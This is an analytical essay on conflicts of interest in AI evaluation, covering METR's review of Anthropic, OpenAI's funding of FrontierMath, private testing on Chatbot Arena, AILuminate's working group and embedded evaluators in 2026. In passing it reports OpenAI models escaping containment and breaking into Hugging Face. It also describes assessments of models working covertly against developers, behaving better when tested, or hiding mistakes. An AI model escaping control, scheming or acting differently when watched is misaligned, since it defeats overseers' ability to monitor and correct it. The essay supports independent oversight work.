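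The evaluators also had to use a lot of judgment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The evaluators also had to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Infobae reports, for example, that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

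Readers could not check most of these decisions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He may be right, but readers who cannot see the evidence have more reason to care about the interests of the people who saw it.

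Readers can't tell from the published result whether the job talks influenced it, because it is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high estimate could impress investors just before the company sold shares to the public, and it supported the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. But it could also embarrass Anthropic. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the company seemed to have already crossed a threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

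### What a recusal rule would have required

Under the US audit rule on job negotiations, the evaluator would have had to report the talks, and METR would have replaced the evaluator and had someone review the evaluator's work so far. The reviewer would have had to go through the evaluator's calculations and interview notes and check whether the evaluator had given the evidence the right weight. The final report could have stated when the talks began and what the reviewer found.

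The replacement would have needed Anthropic's permission to see confidential data, and might have taken weeks to understand it. METR could have used a milder rule, similar to the one for heart-disease guidelines, under which the evaluator explained the data to colleagues but had no part in choosing the estimate or wording the conclusions. That would be a reasonable fallback late in a project, but early on it would be better to replace the evaluator.

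Apollo's published rule might not have required recusal. Someone with a signed offer that includes shares surely has a financial interest in the developer, but someone who has had two friendly conversations may not. The audit rule avoids this problem because it explicitly covers negotiations.

A recusal rule would still have let the evaluator take the job the day after METR published. Only a cooling-off period would prevent that, but METR competes with AI companies for staff and could lose good candidates by imposing one. It may be easier to put part of the duty on the developer. Anthropic could agree not to discuss jobs with anyone assessing it until the report is out, and to tell METR if a METR evaluator applies. That agreement would also help when an evaluator fails to report the talks.

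### METR's review of May 2026

METR's record of criticising Anthropic is some evidence that it is independent in practice. The clearest example is its review of the company's case on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

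METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published one review of the original, which kept its weaknesses on the record, and another of the expected revision. It recommended that readers use the review of the original.

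Anthropic does not seem to have punished METR for any of this. By August, METR was inside the company with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR then criticised Anthropic again, finding that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

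A single critical review should still change a reader's mind only moderately. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish criticism this sharp of an argument this weak 90 percent of the time, and an evaluator under a developer's influence would do so 40 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but the second should not be close to zero, because an evaluator that never criticises anyone loses its credibility. A reader who started at 50 percent should then put the chance that METR is independent at about 70 percent.

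The review also did not put METR under the greatest pressure it could face. Opus 4.6 had already been out for months, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic could fix its report and keep selling the model. Nobody outside the two organisations knows whether METR would hesitate to report that a valuable model was too dangerous to release, or how Anthropic would respond to that finding.

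We also cannot tell from one review what METR left out of its other reports. METR's March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model was milder, and found the evidence generally clear (METR, 2026). The two reports may have differed in quality, but to check this, another team would have to review both with the same access. Reviews also depend on the people involved, so a frank review by one team in May is weak evidence of how an evaluator who was discussing a job behaved in October.

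METR could also be fully independent and still miss a problem if a developer chose carefully which samples to supply. In its first such review of Anthropic, METR (2025) relied partly on unredacted documents and sample data from the company. In connection with that review, it warned that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the process.

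## Benchmark hosts: FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and AILuminate

A benchmark host ranks many developers against each other, so favouring one also harms its competitors. By contrast, a lenient METR review of Anthropic would mislead readers mainly about Anthropic. FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and AILuminate all have hosts that work with or for companies they rank. FrontierMath tests mathematical ability and Chatbot Arena records which answers users prefer. Neither measures safety, but both are included because their hosts' dual roles are unusually well documented. AILuminate does measure safety, but much less is public about how its host handles conflicts of interest.

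### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, designed FrontierMath as a set of original problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Because the problems were unpublished, a model could not have learned the answers from the internet. Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

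The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements. Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or use shared online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and did not tell others. Its contract barred it from announcing OpenAI's involvement without permission, but Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

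Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it unveiled its o3 model on December 20. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A few hours later, OpenAI presented o3 with a FrontierMath score of just over 25 percent. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that other leading models had scored less than 2 percent. Readers could now learn that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

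That became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

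Besiroglu added that Epoch could check models independently with a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, which suggested that the set was ready. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's score, although he personally believed the score was legitimate. Epoch later explained in a fuller account that the set would contain 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

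Epoch's mistake was more serious than a late acknowledgement, because contributors had to decide whether to take part without knowing who the client was. Some might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. Others may have thought they were helping to build an independent warning system for advanced AI. The public also judged o3's score in December without knowing that OpenAI, which reported the score, owned the test.

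### What a developer gains from seeing the questions

A developer can benefit from early access to test questions even if it never trains a model on them. It can run dozens of experimental models on the benchmark and keep whichever changes raise the score. It can also study the problems and write similar ones for training. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post worried more about these uses than about outright cheating, because a promise not to train on the data would not clearly rule them out.

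Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible, since OpenAI had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3. But outsiders cannot check his claim, and it does not cover later models.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, below the score OpenAI had advertised. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software tools, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. Gaps like this are why a host should run the test itself before a developer advertises a score.

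A held-out set is the usual remedy, but the economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this one was too weak. He wanted Epoch to test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, whereas the agreement gave OpenAI all the questions. His objection has merit, because a company of OpenAI's size could easily pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems.

Epoch later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and also withheld some of them from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states what OpenAI could see in early 2026 and compares the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on problems the company could and could not see.

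| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score where it did not | 42% | 55% |

Epoch AI notes that neither difference is statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because a modest advantage from early access could easily go unnoticed. With 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

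On Tier 4, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 50 percent of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as no evidence of overfitting. But a gap that large suggests that the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide any advantage OpenAI gained from seeing the others. Epoch could check by comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models on both sets. If the held-out problems are easier, every company's models should score higher on them, but OpenAI's scores would rise less than the rest if its models had an unfair advantage. Choosing the held-out problems at random would also make the comparison more reliable.

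Hosts that sell or share test questions should at least put the permitted uses in writing. A contract could forbid using the benchmark to choose between experimental models, or require the developer to report how many times it ran the test. Compliance would be hard to verify, but if an employee spoke out, a developer that had broken a written contract would face a much greater risk of a lawsuit than one that had broken a vague verbal promise.

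### Epoch's record since the apology

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its public record since then has been fairly good. It states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, Epoch disclosed both and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. It then published an unfavourable Tier 4 score of 2 percent.

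Epoch also changed the terms for a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which it owns outright and which consists of questions no mathematician has solved. Developers can pay for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Early access is less of a problem here, because nobody has the answers and a correct solution is a real discovery however many attempts it took. A buyer can still make more attempts than its competitors, but Epoch does not publish percentage scores that would turn that advantage into a higher ranking.

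In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch lists the audit among its engagements with OpenAI, so a company with models on the leaderboard seems to have helped correct the test. There is no sign that this favoured OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version at release. The errors probably distorted scores more than the funding did.

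Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among Epoch's clients but gives amounts only for donations. Readers cannot work out what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI unless Epoch also publishes what its clients pay. The share is probably small by now, since one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

On the same page, Epoch discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will grow in the scenarios where its work matters most. US audit rules would forbid an auditor from investing directly in a client. An organisation that tells the public how fast AI is improving would be more credible without a financial interest in the answer, even though one benchmark score is unlikely to move share prices much. A broad index fund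 would serve Epoch's purpose nearly as well.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions. They read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these votes, called battles, into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. Concealing the models' names stops voters from favouring a brand. But the host decides which models appear, how often they appear and when to retire them.

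*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how the host had used this discretion. Its data covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper reports 2 million battles, while Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports more than 2.8 million.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that a few large developers had privately tested many variants of a model there before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it launched Llama 4. The scores of the unreleased variants stayed private.

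The large developers also received much more data. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4 and 19.2 percent of it, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. On some days the host showed an OpenAI or Google model in up to 34 percent of battles, about ten times the highest rate for a model from the nonprofit Allen AI. The host had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, and officially listed only 47 as retired. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 were open models.

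This data gives developers a form of early access to the test. Chatbot Arena has no answer key, but a developer that sees more prompts learns more about what visitors ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by training a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

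The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and that they started the study because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Their interest is a good reason to check the findings against the host's reply, but they learned about the private tests through Cohere's direct experience of the leaderboard.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

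Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from earlier, has a model with a true score of 1300, and a rival's model has a true score of 1310. Because the number of votes is limited, measured scores have a random error, typically 10 points in either direction. Corvane enters five identical copies of its model under different names, and they score 1294, 1308, 1299, 1315 and 1289. Their average, 1301, is close to the model's true score. If only the 1315 appears on the leaderboard, Corvane overtakes a better model.

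Rating shopping inflated bond ratings in the same way, and the inflation grows with the number of attempts. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be too high, on average, by the following amounts.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
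| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra attempts help most, so a cap has to be low to have much effect. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three variants at a time.

In practice, variants differ, so when a developer tests 27 of them and releases the highest-scoring one, its score partly reflects people's real preference for the model and partly luck. The leaderboard score alone does not show how much is due to each.

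### The operator's reply

The organisation that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, disputed much of the paper. It argued that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so a gain there does not prove an equal gain on Chatbot Arena. These are reasonable points, though in its reply Arena did not dispute the number of variants Meta tested.

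Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open models' share, and said the correct share was 40.9 percent. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models with only their weights public, a total of 38.6 percent.

The most important disagreement is about how long the inflation lasts. Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the same selection does not affect the new votes. If Corvane's best copy started 20 points too high, an equal number of new votes would cut the inflation to about 10 points, leaving Corvane roughly level with its rival. Nine times as many new votes as original ones would cut it to 2 points. Arena estimates that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as more votes come in.

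Arena is right that the bias fades, but the early score may matter most, because journalists and customers are most attentive when a model launches. Cohere had also submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. In its reply, Arena dismissed the difference as normal statistical noise and quoted margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. If these are 95 percent margins, the typical error is at least 10 points, which helps Arena's critics because it is enough for a developer to gain from picking the luckiest of many variants.

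Live Science reports another defence, that developers do not choose which score to disclose because the leaderboard shows only the score of the model they release. But developers can decide which model to release after seeing all their private scores.

Arena promised to state that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. This would warn readers at the right time, but the ten-model threshold looks too high. A developer that tested exactly ten identical copies would avoid the label and still get about three-quarters of the score inflation it could get from testing 27.

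Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently. Developers might then stop testing unreleased models there, since the scores could reveal their plans to competitors. Arena could get most of the benefit by basing each model's public score only on votes cast after its release. This would remove the inflation due to luck, though there would be a short wait for a reliable score. Publishing the number of variants each developer had tested would also help.

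### From research project to business

In 2025 the project became a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Its conflict of interest is now much more direct, because the companies on its leaderboard are also potential customers. Visitors' votes limit how far it could favour one of them, because it cannot write in a higher score. It would have to use its control over sampling, retirement and private testing. Singh and colleagues criticised its decisions in these areas before the business existed.

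Some favouritism could come from ordinary commercial judgment. Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable for users. The best models tend to come from the largest developers, who are also likely to be the most valuable customers. Arena also tests unreleased models only when it has capacity, so somebody has to decide whose models to test when capacity runs short. A published queue, or equal quotas for customers and non-customers, would keep the sales team out of that decision.

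The September 2025 leaderboard policy from LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. The company has published the code for its rankings, releases a fraction of its data and logs changes to its methods. The company therefore says in the policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard, but this overstates what outsiders can do, because the released data may not show how often each model appeared or how its private variants scored. An outside auditor with access to the full records could check both. The company could also publish a list of the ranked developers that pay it, much as Epoch does.

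### AILuminate and its working group

MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits best known for benchmarks of computer hardware. In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, which tests how often a chat model gives unsafe answers in twelve hazard categories, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) describes. A conflict of interest at AILuminate could affect safety more directly than one at FrontierMath or Chatbot Arena, because a developer could cite a good grade as evidence that its product is safe.

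AI developers helped to build AILuminate. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the working group behind it included technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, alongside academics and civil society representatives. The technical paper, *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), also lists authors from RAND, a research organisation, and the European Commission's AI Office. This mix probably made the benchmark better informed and easier for industry to accept, but Google, Meta and Microsoft all make models of the kind it grades.

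MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which announces an increase from June 2025, lists dues of $90,000 a year plus an equal joining fee for businesses with at least 500 employees. These members get voting rights, a say in future plans, and opportunities to chair working groups. Because large members pay the same standard fee, a single developer has much less financial hold over MLCommons than OpenAI had over FrontierMath, and the bigger concern is the influence that comes with membership.

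The working group is open to anyone, with no particular experience or education required, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. This reduces the companies' influence, though perhaps not by much. The group met every Friday morning in 2024, and a large developer can pay several employees to attend, while a volunteer has to find the time.

MLCommons gives developers a practice set but keeps the prompts for its official test secret, so a developer should not be able to train its model on them. FrontierMath gave its funder much more than a practice set. MLCommons' secrecy depends on everyone who handles the prompts, including the outside suppliers it paid to write some of them. MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group* included an invitation to apply. A supplier that also sold training data to a developer could pass on what it knew, even unintentionally. MLCommons could require suppliers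 to disclose such clients, or bar suppliers that have them from writing prompts for the official test.

Secrecy also does nothing about the grading rules, which the working group helps to write. If the group decided that a chatbot may give specific medical advice as long as it adds a warning, every model that routinely adds one would get a better grade. Competitors in the group would probably object to a rule that favoured only one company's model, but they have less reason to object to a lenient rule that helps them all.

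MLCommons also prohibits publishing any result that is not from an official test, under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. This seems to prevent the problem at Chatbot Arena, because a developer cannot run the practice test 27 times and advertise the best score. But a university team that found a model did much worse than its official grade could not publish that finding as an AILuminate result either. An exception for independent researchers who publish their full method would fix this without helping developers advertise lucky scores.

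There is some evidence that the benchmark's developers are willing to find fault with it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the developers of an early version identified ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix these problems for version 1.0. They found many more problems in the following months, and the paper's catalogue of benchmark failures includes those with no known fix.

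No published rule seems to require a developer's employees to recuse themselves from decisions about AILuminate, although MLCommons' bylaws or internal policies may do so. In 2024 the working group listed governance among its tasks, aiming to define principles and policies for "trustworthy decision making". A recusal rule would be an obvious part of those policies.

The rule for heart-disease guidelines would suit AILuminate better than a hands-on evaluation by METR, because the working group makes most of its important decisions in discussion. Developers' employees could explain how their models work and comment on drafts, but would not vote on what counts as an unsafe answer, where to set the grade boundaries or whether to publish a disputed result. The rule would have to cover every developer's employees, not only those whose own model was under discussion, since they all gain from lenient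 grades. MLCommons might then struggle to find enough qualified voters. It could start with the academics and civil society members it already has, and pay them for their time.

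## Evaluators placed inside AI companies in 2026

Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises, often on its computers, and learn much of what they know from its staff, whereas a benchmark host can do most of its work from its own office. Embedded evaluators can find problems that no outside test would reveal, but the developer also has more ways to influence them. Few such arrangements existed before September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed the idea.

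### From the Hugging Face incident to a shared pledge

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to examine the incident, according to CNBC (2026), and METR took no payment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team spent six days on site over three visits. The team had so much material to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the incident.

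In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on September 12 that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum also cites statements of support from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

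The White House document that executives of six companies signed on September 29 is less demanding. It is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding", CNBC reports. The auditor or evaluator it calls for need not be embedded, so a developer could probably comply by paying an accounting firm to read its safety policy once a year. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it cited this document and did not mention Altman's promise.

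### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. According to NPR, for example, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but received four. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

More testing time would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test, but an evaluator inside the company can look at how it behaved during real work.

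UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, as well as records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These records include the rewards the model received and, where available, its written reasoning. Apollo can also question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. If a checkpoint had started hiding its mistakes, Apollo could look for the rewards that encouraged this.

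### The evaluators' open letter

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five conditions for credibly embedding evaluators in AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories head evaluation organisations and would benefit if developers had to let more evaluators in.

The first condition is independence. A frontier developer should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment or reward depend on its findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control and mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them.

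The clause on other business has the most immediate effect, because Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, seems to fail it. NPR reports that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in business, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. This dual role matters because a damaging finding about Anthropic's models could make them harder for Accenture to sell to its clients. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, so they are somewhat separate from the part of the firm that promotes Anthropic's tools, but Accenture owns both.

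The letter does not define "significant". A limit based on the evaluator's total income, like the one in the accountants' ethics code, would allow a firm as large as Accenture to do a great deal of other work for a developer. A fixed dollar limit would be stricter for large firms, and a ban on selling or promoting the assessed developer's products would be simpler than either.

Under the second condition, developers would embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This could help readers discount a biased report, but only if the evaluators examine some of the same evidence. If they all have separate tasks, no other evaluator will be able to contradict a lenient one.

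Under the third condition, evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the developer's board without anyone filtering what they say. The developer may redact a report only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Intellectual property" may be too broad a category to limit redactions much. Anthropic could probably have used it to justify heavily redacting METR's November assessment.

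The letter's fourth condition calls for protecting evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and for continuing their funding after a critical report. The letter does not specify a right to return for the next assessment, though evaluators with secure funding may fear losing that access most.

The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including to the systems and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments. Evaluators should also be able to talk candidly and one to one with relevant staff.

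The letter's biggest omission is a proposal for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. A developer could meet all five of the letter's conditions for the relationship and still pick the most lenient organisation that qualifies.

### What developers' guidance asks for

Developers have published their own guidance, including the Frontier Model Forum's report of August 2025, and much of it concerns the quality of evaluations. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 emphasises valid tests, safeguards and well-structured harnesses, according to Ellis's *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2026). A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. Good harnesses matter because a poor one can make a dangerous model look harmless, but they do not stop an evaluator with a conflict of interest from describing the results too favourably.

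OpenAI dealt with money and publication more directly in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. The open letter also bans tying payment to results. Developers can easily accept this ban because they could still reward a favourable report with further work or better access.

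OpenAI's position on publication was very different from the letter's. OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts classify the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Assessors under those terms needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what restrictions they had accepted.

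Four days after the open letter, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One of them gives the developer time to fix findings before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible if an evaluator finds a security hole that criminals could use. For other findings, the developer could use the delay to fix the fault and then receive a report on the fixed version. The evaluator should therefore describe the original fault in its report, as METR did when it published its review of Anthropic's unrevised risk report.

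### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
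| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not settled the scope. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. The four tasks also overlap too little to provide the comparison requested in the open letter.

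Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. That comes close to meeting the letter's condition on access to the board.

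Other terms fall well short of the letter. OpenAI can request redactions of any "non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedding is supposed to reveal what happens before release, so this restriction removes much of its value to the public. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

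OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer is badly placed to screen for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a strong reason to object to someone with ties to Anthropic, but much less reason to object to someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI. It could also reject a known critic and give security as the reason. Transluce could reduce these risks by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and why. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period would be most useful if it stopped OpenAI from recruiting its assessors soon after they report.

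Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that embedded evaluation has no standards yet.

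Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right to explain the limits of its work is an improvement on the 2025 contracts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

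Apollo's earlier work for OpenAI creates another conflict. The two have stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals). Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert control. If OpenAI adopted advice from the earlier project, Apollo would be reviewing its own contribution. Apollo's reports could identify any methods based on its advice, and somebody else could assess them.

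Apollo's dependence on OpenAI for access has not so far stopped it from criticising the company publicly. In early December, three weeks into the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the promised access and had reduced the scope of the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, and criticised the attempt to apply pressure while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. This makes it hard to judge who is right about the access. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which would embarrass OpenAI.

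### Goodfire's ties to two rivals

The company Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Menlo Ventures led the round and at least five other firms took part, so Anthropic probably supplied well under half the money. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic may no longer hold the stake.

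If Anthropic has kept its shares, several of the rules in earlier sections would apply differently.

| Rule | Effect of Anthropic's stake on Goodfire's work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Goodfire must disclose it |
| The evaluators' open letter | Goodfire must disclose and mitigate any conflict, and is excluded only if Anthropic owns or governs it |
| Transluce's policy, if Goodfire adopted it | Disclosure of funding from a competitor, but no automatic recusal |
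| Heart-disease guideline rule, for a person with a similar tie | May join the discussion but not vote |

None of these would clearly require Goodfire to decline the work. Recusing one employee would not help, because the whole company has the conflict. Disclosure seems enough if Anthropic's stake is small and comes with no board seat or special rights to information. Goodfire could settle much of the question by publishing these details. OpenAI also has reason to ask for them, since it is letting a company part-owned by a rival look inside unreleased models.

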